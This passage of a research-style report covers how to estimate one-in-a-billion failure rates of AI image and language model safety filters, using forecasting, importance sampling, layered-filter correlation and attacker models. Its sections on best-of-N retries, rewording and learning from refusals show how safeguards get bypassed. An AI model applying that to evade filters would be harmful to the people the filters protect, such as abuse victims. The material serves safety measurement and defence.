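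By the same rule of three, a perfect score on 100 adaptors, for example, would only show an error rate below about 3%. That accuracy could still be very useful to a website that hosts thousands of models and wants to remove the ones built for abuse. A commercial image service has a different problem, because nobody designed its generator to make such pictures. The method can detect that someone has specialised a model for abuse, but it doesn't measure how often a general-purpose model would produce an abuse picture that its filters missed.

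## Can rare failures be estimated from fewer tests?

Showing that a filter's failure rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion pictures without a failure, partly because each test records only whether the filter failed. Statisticians can estimate how often rare events happen from far fewer trials, either by extrapolating from near misses or by making failures more common and then correcting for it. Since 2025 several groups have tried these methods on language models.

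### Forecasting the worst prompt

Generation involves chance, so running the same prompt twice usually gives two different results. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted output in a single run. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 runs will almost always look safe in a test that runs it only once.

Many prompts that get a safe answer once will get a harmful one if repeated enough times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open language models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3%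 to 17.9%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to predict what happens with far more prompts than anyone has tested. They relied on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The method has four steps, in which all logarithms are natural:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
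2. Convert each one into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score is about −3.0 for one in a billion, −1.5 for one in 100 and 0.4 for one in two.
3. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For high scores the theory suggests a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores.
4. The worst of n prompts should score near the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

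For example, suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of one in a million for the top 1% of prompts and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. Then a is about −5.7 and b is about −19.5, and the line continues as follows.

| Number of prompts | Forecast chance that the worst prompt fails in one run |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
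| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2 |

The worst prompt in the test fails so rarely that it looks harmless unless someone runs it thousands of times. But if a million users each had one prompt, the forecast is that one of those prompts would fail about once every 15 tries.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared the forecast with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly didn't need to run each prompt many times, because a language model assigns a probability to any given text, so they could calculate the chance of one particular harmful sentence directly.

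The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the rest must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it understates the risk.

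The same researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure when n different prompts each run once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be calculated from the earlier formula for a clean week, using a separate probability for each prompt. This is closer to what an image service needs. Forecasts based on 1,000 prompts estimated this chance for up to 500,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. The chance could be high even when no single prompt failed often.

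In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers ran each prompt 100 or 500 times on Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. The average forecasting error for the worst prompt fell to a factor of about 1.5. However, the forecasts went no further than 10,000 prompts and concerned failures common enough to show up in a few hundred runs.

### When the forecast holds

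*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) works out when such forecasts should be accurate. The scores of the worst prompts have to follow a straight line, which they don't if, for example, the scores form a bell curve. The test also has to include the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures in real use. (The paper also corrects the sign before b in the original paper's formula for Q(n).)

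If both conditions hold, the forecast tends to be somewhat too high for nearly any test size a developer would choose. That is reassuring, because an overestimate makes developers more careful. But if the test misses a rare and dangerous group of prompts, the forecast can be much too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a small language model that had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were only moderately good at extracting it, and a few were very good. They made the very good prompts so rare that a small test usually missed them, while a larger set usually included about three. In one example, the forecast works out to a 35% chance that the worst prompt would reveal the password, and the true figure was 93%.

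The researchers then trained the model to make its failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error about 60-fold. This is promising, but the training data included the same kind of rare prompts, so a developer would already have to know about the dangerous group.

An image service probably has many such groups, because a new trend or slang word can create one overnight. Suppose one request in 10 million belongs to a group that the filters handle badly. A test of a million randomly chosen requests has a 90% chance of including none from that group, but OpenAI's service would receive about 400 of them a week if every request produced one picture.

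### Importance sampling

Another approach is to test a version of the model that fails more often and then correct for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If P(x) is the chance that the original model produces output x, and Q(x) is the chance that the altered version does, the estimated failure rate from N runs of the altered version is

(1/N) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all the failures

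The weight of a failure x is P(x)/Q(x), the probability that the original generator produces it divided by the probability that the altered version does. Suppose the original fails on some prompt 10 times in a million. 1,000 runs would then have a 99% chance of producing no failures. If the altered version fails on the same prompt one time in ten, 1,000 runs give about 100 failures. Each is 10,000 times more likely to come from the altered version than from the original, so it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The total is 0.01 failures in 1,000 runs, or 10 in a million, which matches the original's true rate. The estimate would typically be within about 10% of the truth, and getting that precision from the original would take about 11 million runs.

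The method can fail badly if the altered version breaks the rules in different ways from the original. Suppose that nine of those 10 failures in a million are of a second kind, which the altered version produces only once in a million runs. In 999 out of 1,000 such tests, no failure of the second kind appears, and the estimate is about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining test, one appears with a weight of 9, and the estimate is about 9,000 in a million. The average over all the tests is correct, but nearly every tester would get the low figure and see no sign of a problem.

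Angell and colleagues made their altered versions by steering. They took the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, and added it to the model's activity while it answered. They also blended the steered model with the original and switched back to the original partway through an answer, so that the weights would vary less. With 1,000 runs per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 runs of the original model. They reported that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

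That saving is useful but small compared with what an image service needs, since a twentyfold saving would still leave 150 million of the 3 billion pictures to test. The comparison also provides little evidence about much rarer failures, because 10,000 ordinary runs can't measure a probability far below one in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) got much further in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by retraining the model itself to fail more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model's behaviour. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with the training included.

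The events were harmless, such as a particular word appearing in a text of up to 50 words or word pieces. The researchers chose them because their true probabilities are easy to calculate. At every step, a language model gives a probability for each possible next word, so even a text without the particular word helps to show how likely that word was to appear. Checking a one-in-a-billion rate to within 10% by ordinary sampling would have taken about 100 billion runs.

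This is the best evidence that a rate of one in a billion can be estimated, though the models were small (the larger had 2.6 billion parameters) and the estimates were rough. In the tests on GPT-2, an old and very small model, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. For a true rate of one in a billion, that means an estimate anywhere from one in 16 billion to one in 60 million. Yang and colleagues also stressed that a tester can't use the observed weights to prove that the altered model covers every way of failing, because any failures it misses don't appear in the sample.

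Researchers can also extrapolate from an altered model. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blended a 4-billion-parameter model with a version of it that no longer refused requests. They measured how often various blends complied with a harmful request. Once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share of the blend rose, so they extended the line to estimate the compliance rate of the original model alone.

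This method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs and did better than importance sampling. However, the comparison only tested how well it separated prompts that the model answered at least once in 100,000 runs from those it never answered. A method can do this well and still give the wrong probability for each prompt. Pernice and Aranguri also acknowledged that they had observed the straight line in only one model.

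### Methods from physics

Physicists and chemists have techniques for simulating rare events, such as unusual changes in a group of molecules. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied some of these techniques to a tiny language model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it would continue a fixed opening with text that is very hard to read.

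The method starts with a finished story, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, with a preference for harder text. Over thousands of repetitions, the stories become more extreme. The researchers increased the preference in ten stages, with 40,000 repetitions at each. Because they knew how strong the preference was, they could remove its effect mathematically and combine the results with 200,000 ordinary stories.

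According to the conference summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study texts that should occur once in a hundred trillion. That is far rarer than the failures an image service needs to measure, but nobody has checked the figure directly. Some estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the number of repetitions. They concluded that these estimates were probably of the right order of magnitude.

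Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, whose true probabilities they knew. It found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They attributed this to the method changing one text a little at a time, which makes it hard to reach failures that are very different from ordinary outputs. Dorman and colleagues had already noted that the method needs a score that rises smoothly towards the event, as reading difficulty does. Many safety failures lack such a score because they either happen or don't.

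Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used a related method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). The method varies the prompts and needs no access to the model's internals. It starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 10% that produce the most extreme responses and makes variations of those prompts. It then repeats the selection and variation, and each round reaches events ten times rarer. Using 3,700 runs, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, would produce a response of at least 20,000 tokens (words or word pieces) for about one in 3,000 of their prompts.

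By the same arithmetic, about 8,200 runs would be enough to estimate a one-in-a-billion failure rate. But the researchers claimed accuracy only for the range they had checked against ordinary sampling, and this rate is far outside it. The method also needs a score, such as response length, that shows when a prompt is getting closer to a failure.

### What changes for pictures

Nearly all of this research is about text. *SCARCE* (2026) tested a related method on a classifier that labels pictures of handwritten digits, not on an image generator. The method reduced the average error 400- to 500-fold compared with an older technique, but this result is little evidence of how often a commercial generator would produce a forbidden picture that its filters miss.

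Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one harmful sentence directly, but this method doesn't work well for pictures. A huge number of different pictures would count as the same failure, so a tester would probably have to run each prompt many times to estimate how often it fails.

Importance sampling may be easier to adapt. Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture guided by a prompt. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) found that choosing the starting noise carefully can let a model draw an unusual subject that it normally fails to draw. A tester could therefore favour noise that tends to produce failures. The weights would be simple to calculate because the probability of any starting noise is known.

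The difficulty is that the noise contains so many numbers. Suppose there are 16,384 and the tester shifts each one by a tenth of its standard deviation. The effects of these small shifts multiply, so the weights of two pictures could easily differ by a factor of several hundred thousand. A few pictures would then determine the whole estimate. The tester would have to find a much smaller shift, in only the directions that affect whether the filter fails.

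Altering the generator to produce more forbidden pictures doesn't make the filters miss a larger share of them. Methods that approach a failure in steps need a score that shows how close they are. The filter's own score is a poor guide because it is low for the forbidden pictures that the filter misses, which are the ones the tester wants to find. The tester would need a separate, better judge.

On the other hand, these methods would make judging much easier, because people could check a few thousand pictures by hand but not 3 billion. They would have to check carefully, since false alarms don't become rarer along with the failures. If the judge wrongly flags one ordinary picture with a weight of about 1 in a sample of 1,000, the estimated failure rate is at least one in 1,000.

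Most of these methods also require producing many failures. Schwarzer and Niekum pointed out that this may be unacceptable when the failures themselves do harm. CSAM is the clearest case, because a developer would have to build a model that makes more of it.

### From a thousandfold forecast to one in a billion

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had measured. OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 used 3,112 pictures. Even if each picture came from a different prompt, a forecast for a thousand times as many prompts would cover only about 3 million requests. The service makes more than a thousand times that many pictures in a week.

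To forecast failures in a week of 4 billion requests from a sample a thousandth that size, a tester would need 4 million prompts. Running each one 100 times would produce 400 million pictures, only about seven times fewer than the 3 billion in the direct test. The tester could reduce that number somewhat by stopping early on prompts that seem safe, as Jones and colleagues suggested.

But 100 runs may also be too few. A prompt that never fails in its runs has a measured probability of zero, so it has no score. If every request had the same one-in-a-billion chance of failing, the service would average four failures a week. Yet the 400 million test runs would produce no failures about two times in three, and they would almost never produce enough to give the ten scores needed for the line.

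Testing only requests that seek the harm would be more efficient. In the earlier example, 1 request in 10,000 did so, or 400,000 a week. A forecast that extrapolates a thousandfold would then need 400 prompts, which makes forecasting a whole week look feasible. However, the result would depend on how many harmful requests people send, leave out accidental failures on harmless requests, and assume that 400 prompts can represent everything people try.

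Jones and colleagues thought their method could extrapolate further than a thousandfold, because billions of queries are only a little further along the line on a logarithmic graph. The calculation is no harder, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. A larger volume of queries will also include more rare groups of prompts that were missing from the test.

### The estimate depends on the prompts

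All these methods estimate a failure rate for particular prompts, or for an assumed mixture of them. When Eshra and colleagues generated random prompts in different ways, their estimate for the same model and the same behaviour changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They warned against treating any of these figures as the rate in real use.

Their prompts were artificial, but ordinary rewording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get past any safeguard. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate based on the original wording would have been almost useless for predicting the risk from people who worded the same request differently.

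As a partial solution, they used estimates for 30% of the rewritten requests to predict, fairly well, how bad the worst of the other 70% would be. This worked because both groups came from the same source. A company could likewise draw its test prompts from recent traffic, but it would keep changing, and a deliberate attacker looks for prompts unlike the usual traffic.

A very small group of requests can cause a large share of the failures. Suppose a company correctly estimates a failure rate of one in a billion for the requests it knows about, but 1 request in 100 million is of a kind it missed, and these fail one time in ten. They add another one in a billion, so the true rate is double the estimate. At OpenAI's volume, this would mean about 40 such requests and four extra failures a week. A random sample of a million requests would have a 99% chance of including none of them.

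## Do several filters together reach one in a billion?

A service that checks each request and picture with several filters can have a very low failure rate even if no single filter is especially reliable. Suppose it uses nine filters, each misses 10% of harmful pictures, and their mistakes are unrelated. One harmful picture in ten gets past the first filter, one in ten of those gets past the next, and so on. The share that gets past all nine is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

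Five filters would be enough if the target is one failure per billion pictures delivered, because most requests are harmless. In the earlier example, 1 request in 10,000 sought the harm, so the safeguards could let through 1 in 100,000 of those requests and still meet the target. Five filters that each miss 10% would achieve that rate even if the model drew everything people asked for.

The calculation assumes that the filters fail independently, so each one misses 10% of harmful pictures, even among those that got past all the others. But pictures that have got past four filters may be unusually hard to recognise, and the fifth filter could miss far more than 10% of them.

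### How often OpenAI's two layers failed together

OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0 has enough detail to check this for two layers, a prompt layer that assesses the request and an image layer that assesses the picture. OpenAI recorded which of the pictures that broke its rules each layer would have caught on its own. If the layers were independent, the share that both miss would be the product of their miss rates.

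| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Prompt layer missed | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Image layer missed | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Both would miss, if independent | 20 (2.9%) | 56 (12.0%) |
| Both missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In thinking mode, the result is almost exactly what we would expect if the layers failed independently. In the ordinary mode, the image layer missed 17% of the pictures that the prompt layer missed, but 11% of those that the prompt layer caught. If the layers were independent, about 4% of such tests would show 27 or more shared misses, so this is fairly weak evidence that the layers fail together.

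The layers were therefore close to independent on this set of pictures, and using both helped a lot. In the ordinary mode, the prompt layer cut the number of undetected pictures from 87 to 27. But the combined miss rate was still 4% in one mode and 12.5% in the other, far above 1 in 100,000.

The OpenAI card for Images 2.5, from September 2026, reports only the combined result of the filters, so nobody can repeat this check with it. Unsafe pictures got through on 1.09% of the test prompts for the main model, Sunburst, and 1.41% for the other model, Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. Neither difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant. The 1.64% is nearly double the 0.87% of pictures that got through in April, so the result seems to depend at least as much on the test as on the model version.

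### From 27 pictures to 3,500 a week

The 27 undetected pictures were 0.87% of all pictures in the ordinary-mode test. If 1 request in 10,000 in real use were like the test prompts, 4 billion pictures a week would include 400,000 such requests and about 3,500 failures, or about 4,400 failures at the 1.09% rate from the Images 2.5 test. The 1-in-10,000 share is only an assumption to show the scale, because the test doesn't represent ordinary traffic.

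A rate of one in a billion allows four failures a week. With the same safeguards, the service would reach that limit after about 460 requests like the test prompts each week.

Three more layers that each miss 10% would cut 3,500 failures to about four if they were independent of the existing ones. The April test shows how much one extra safeguard helped.

### An extra safeguard that changed little

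Thinking mode works earlier in the process than the filters, and it cut the share of pictures that broke the rules from 22.0% to 6.7%. If the filters had still missed 3.9% of the bad pictures, only 0.26% of all pictures would have been failures.

The actual figure was 0.84%, almost the same as the 0.87% in the ordinary mode. At the ordinary mode's miss rate, the filters would have missed 18 of the 464 bad pictures, but they missed 58.

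The likely explanation is that the model makes a request safe when it can tell that the request is harmful. Those are mostly requests the filters would have caught anyway, so the ones left over are harder for them to catch. The prompt layer's miss rate was more than twice as high in thinking mode, and the image layer's was nearly twice as high. Thinking mode can also search the web and make several pictures from one prompt, which may have contributed to the higher miss rates.

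So the safeguard prevented about 70% of the bad pictures but almost none of the failures. The ordinary mode had only 27 failures, so the true benefit could be somewhat larger, but it is clearly far smaller than multiplying the rates would suggest. The two filters were nearly independent of each other in both modes, but neither seems to have been independent of the model's training.

### Why separate safeguards fail on the same cases

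Software engineers once hoped to make programs extremely reliable in a similar way. Separate teams would each write a program for the same task, and the system would use the majority answer, so that one team's mistake wouldn't matter. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

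Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, without working together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs failed on about 0.07% of the inputs on average, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

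Several students made mistakes on the same inputs because those inputs were harder to handle correctly, not because the students had copied from each other. For example, some programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. That is correct in theory but gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already worked out the mathematics in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. In terms of filters, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen filter, out of all those that developers might build for the task, misses picture x. If two teams build their filters separately, both filters miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all harmful pictures, this gives

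chance that both miss = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from picture to picture. It is zero only if every picture is equally hard. In practice some pictures are harder than others, so even filters whose developers never had contact will fail together more often than independence predicts.

The table shows how this effect grows as a service adds filters. In one version, half of the harmful pictures are easy to recognise and half are hard, and each filter misses 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. In the other, 1 harmful picture in 1,000 gets past every filter, and each filter misses 10% of the rest.

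| Filters | All pictures equally hard | Half easy, half hard | 1 in 1,000 unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 500 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8,100 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 6.2 million | 1 in 1,000 |

With two filters, a small shared blind spot is almost impossible to notice. In a test the size of OpenAI's, with 685 harmful pictures, an average of 7 or 8 would get past both filters instead of 7. With nine filters, the same blind spot makes the miss rate a million times higher than it would be if the filters failed independently. So a good result with two filters is very weak evidence of how nine would perform.

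Difficulty also varies a lot in practice. In the Images 2.5 test, OpenAI blocked unsafe results for 89.1% of the sexual prompts and let them through for 0.52%. For prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, it blocked 10.2% and let through 2.86%. By this measure, the filters missed about 0.6% of the unsafe results in one category and 22% in the other. These figures come from a handful of failures, but the gap is too large to be chance. (The test found no failures at all for extremism, but the percentages are consistent with only 39 prompts, in which case the true rate could still be over 7%.)

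### Shared parts and shared blind spots

The layers of an image service also have more in common than the students' programs did. In OpenAI's system, the same safety reasoning model checks both the generator's input and the picture that comes out. If that model fails to recognize a new hate symbol, it may let the symbol through at both points. Layers that apply the same written policy share its gaps. A filter trained on another filter's decisions can learn the other filter's mistakes. And someone who keeps rewording a request until it works is in effect searching for the cases where all the layers fail.

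The grader in the test can miss the same violations as the layers, which makes the layers look more independent than they are. In the ordinary-mode test, the grader judged 2,427 pictures safe. Suppose 20 of these actually broke the rules, and both layers missed them too. Counting them would raise the number of violations that both layers missed from 27 to 47, while about 27 would be expected if the layers failed independently. Grading errors in less than 1% of the supposedly safe pictures would turn a slight tendency to fail together into a strong one.

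The best remedy is to build filters that work in different ways. *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. A covariance then replaces the variance in the formula, and it measures whether the pictures hard for one method are also hard for the other. If the pictures hard for one are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair does better than two independent filters.

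François and colleagues pointed out that CSAM classifiers trained on real abuse pictures fail in different ways from those that combine nudity detection with an age estimate. A service that used both kinds would probably gain more than one that used two classifiers of the same kind.

But adding a different method only helps with pictures it can detect. OpenAI has described checking uploads with both hash matching and a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn. Only the classifier can catch newly generated pictures, so the service has just one layer of filtering for those.

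### When a layer works less well for some children

Rodriguez and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's November 2026 CSAM classifier had lower recall for Black children. Such a weakness in one layer could grow if other layers share it. Suppose a service had nine layers that all had that classifier's recall figures and missed images independently within each group.

| Group | One layer misses | All nine miss |
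|---|---|---|
| Black children | 38.7% | 1 in 5,100 |
| Other group with the lowest recall | 15.5% | 1 in 19 million |
| Other group with the highest recall | 9.7% | 1 in 1.3 billion |

With one layer, the miss rate for Black children is four times as high as for the best-protected group, and with nine layers it is about 250,000 times as high. The service would need 22 layers to bring the miss rate for Black children down to one in a billion.

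It is unknown whether other classifiers have the same weakness. Rodriguez and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect similar biases, because researchers have found them in image filters before, but no other developer had published comparable results. OpenAI depends on other organisations for its abuse data, and any gap in that data would affect every classifier trained on it. Rodriguez and colleagues expected classifiers trained on a separate British database to perform differently. Those classifiers would be much more useful as a second layer if they had different weaknesses.

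Platforms have relied on only a few classifiers to find new abuse pictures, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. Two companies may use the same one, so a picture that gets past one company's filter may also get past the other's.

OpenAI's card also reports weaker results for pictures of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier on video, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), a post by ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software. Images 2.6 can make short animations, so the lack of video testing may matter for image services too.

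### What a stricter threshold costs

A company can also make its existing filters stricter, but this produces more false positives. Most filters score each picture and block it if the score is above a threshold, which the company can lower. At OpenAI's volume, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would block 4 million harmless pictures a week.

The table shows what happens to a filter that starts at that point with 90% recall. The table assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless pictures form two bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real scores.

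| Recall | Share of harmless pictures blocked | Harmless pictures blocked per week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 4 million |
| 99% | 2.0% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 10% | 400 million |
| 99.99% | 26% | 1.0 billion |
| 99.999% | 46% | 1.8 billion |

To miss only 1 harmful picture in 100,000, this filter would have to block nearly half of the pictures people make, and no company would sell such a service.

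If filters are independent, adding more of them raises recall while blocking far fewer harmless pictures than changing a single filter's threshold. Two independent filters at the original threshold would reach 99% recall and block about 8 million harmless pictures a week instead of 82 million. Five would reach 99.999% and block about 20 million. Filters that tend to miss the same harmful pictures would catch fewer of them and lose much of this advantage, though their false alarms may also overlap, so they would block fewer harmless pictures.

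### Most flags are wrong when harm is rare

The false alarms would also far outnumber the harmful pictures. Suppose, as before, that 1 request in 10,000 seeks the harm and the model makes the picture for one in ten of those. The 4 billion pictures in a week then include 40,000 harmful ones. A filter with 90% recall catches 36,000 of them and wrongly flags 4 million other pictures, so only about 1 flag in 110 is correct. If harmful pictures were ten times rarer, about 1 flag in 1,100 would be correct.

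In a test where half the pictures were harmful, 99.9% of the same filter's flags would be correct. ROOST praised OpenAI for explaining in the classifier's card why precision can differ so much between a test and real use.

The CSAM classifier's early results are far better than 1 in 110. According to Newsroom America, reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse pictures. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

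These figures don't give the false positive rate, because that also depends on how common abuse pictures were among the ones checked. If one picture in a million were abusive and the classifier caught 90% of them, a precision of 72% would require a false positive rate of about one in 3 million. If abuse pictures were a hundred times more common, a rate of about one in 30,000 would give the same precision. The 72% also covers only high-confidence flags. A company that wants to miss as few abuse pictures as possible also has to act on less certain flags, and a larger share of those will be wrong.

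Wrong flags are particularly serious for CSAM because an innocent person can lose their account or be reported to the authorities. Organisations that want to use OpenAI's classifier therefore need a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC, as ROOST explained. At ten seconds a picture, reviewing 4 million false alarms a week would take about 280 people working full time, and nearly every picture they reviewed would be innocent.

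A slower model could recheck the pictures a strict filter flags before the service blocks them. Suppose the strict filter has 99% recall and wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures. If the slower model clears 99% of those false alarms, the service blocks only about 800,000 harmless pictures a week. But if it also wrongly clears 1% of the harmful pictures it rechecks, the combined recall falls to 98%. A second check that can overrule the first reduces false alarms but adds misses, so it can't bring the service closer to one in a billion.

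For the most serious harms, a company can make its service safer by banning a wider category. A service that blocks all sexual pictures doesn't have to judge whether someone in a picture is 17 or 20, and people making birthday cards and slide decks will hardly notice the ban. But the ban doesn't cover abuse pictures without explicit nudity, and the filter still has to recognise which pictures are sexual. In the Images 2.5 test, OpenAI's filters let through unsafe pictures for about 1 in 190 of the sexual prompts.

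## Why does a deliberate attacker change the calculation?

A failure rate per picture is an average over all requests, most of which are harmless. Someone who wants a forbidden picture can choose the prompt, try it again, learn from refusals and copy prompts that worked for others. That person's chance of success can be far above the average, even if the company has measured the average correctly.

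### The average prompt and the worst one

Let w(x) be the share of all requests that use prompt x. Let p(x) be the elicitation probability of x, here the chance that one run produces a forbidden picture that also gets past every filter. If each request produces one picture, then

failure rate per output = the sum of w(x) × p(x) over all prompts

An attacker chooses the prompt x, so w(x), the frequency with which ordinary users send it, no longer matters. The attacker's chance of success in one try is p(x). If the attacker finds the worst prompt, that chance is the highest p(x) for any prompt.

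Suppose a filter fails half the time on certain prompts, which make up 2 in a billion requests, and never fails on any others. Its overall failure rate is one in a billion. In a week of 4 billion requests, 8 would use these prompts and about 4 of those would get past the filter. The service meets its target, but anyone who knows one of the prompts needs only about two tries to get a picture the filter should have blocked.

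A service where every prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing has the same average failure rate as the other service, but an attacker gains nothing by choosing one prompt over another. At one cent per picture, a forbidden picture would cost $10 million on average, compared with two cents at the other service. The attacker's advantage comes entirely from differences between prompts, which the average rate doesn't measure.

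The average failure rate limits how often common prompts can fail. If the average is one in a billion, a prompt that makes up 1 in 10 million requests can fail at most 1% of the time, because otherwise its failures alone would push the average above one in a billion. A prompt rarer than one in a billion requests can fail every time without doing so, and nearly every possible prompt is that rare. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words, most of them nonsense, while OpenAI's service makes about 2 × 10^11 pictures a year. Nearly all possible prompts have therefore never been typed, and those prompts add nothing to the average, however dangerous they are.

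Real attackers don't know which prompt is worst, so their chance of success lies between the average and the maximum, depending on how well they search. Their requests also change the average. If somebody sent one of the prompts that fail half the time another 1,000 times in a week, the service would have about 504 failures instead of 4. Its failure rate would rise to about 1 in 8 million with no change to the model or the filters.

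A near-zero threshold that holds against attackers would have to limit the largest p(x), the failure rate of the prompt most likely to fail. No test can establish that limit. By the rule of three, showing that a single prompt fails less than once in a billion runs takes about 3 billion runs without a failure, and testers can only run prompts they have thought of.

### Trying again

The formula for the chance of at least one failure in a week also applies when someone runs a single prompt K times. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

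If a filter fails on a prompt 1 time in 1,000, an attacker who repeats that prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and 3,000 tries raise the chance to 95%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 1% chance of success per try, which grows to about 60% over 90 tries. They also sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to an old open language model 100 times each. Every request succeeded at least once according to one automatic judge, and half did according to a stricter one.

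Nguyen and colleagues point out that more tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. A high attack success rate after many tries may therefore partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Across many requests, success grows more slowly, because the easy ones fail early and the hard ones remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this to the requests with very low chances per try. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a formula for it. After N tries at each request, the share of requests that have never produced a harmful answer is about

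C × N^(−α)

where C and α depend on how the chances vary between requests. The table compares equal chances with varied ones, using values from one of their simulations (α = 0.4, C = 1.7). In both columns the average chance per try is 9%.

| Tries at each request | Requests that succeed at least once, if all have the same chance | If the chances vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
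| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 96% |

In the last column, roughly 60% of the requests that had failed until then succeed with each tenfold increase in tries after the first ten. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries at each request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

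Some requests keep failing over many tries, which helps the defender, but an attacker can reword a request instead of repeating it. In Angell and colleagues' example, rewording raised the chance of success on each try from about one in a million to 19%. That cut the number of tries needed for an even chance of at least one success from about 700,000 to four.

### Learning from refusals

If only one prompt in a billion works, an attacker guessing at random would need about a billion tries on average. Feedback can greatly shorten the search. If the attacker had a list of a billion prompts containing one that works, and could get truthful answers about which half it was in, each answer would halve the list. Thirty answers would be enough, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion.

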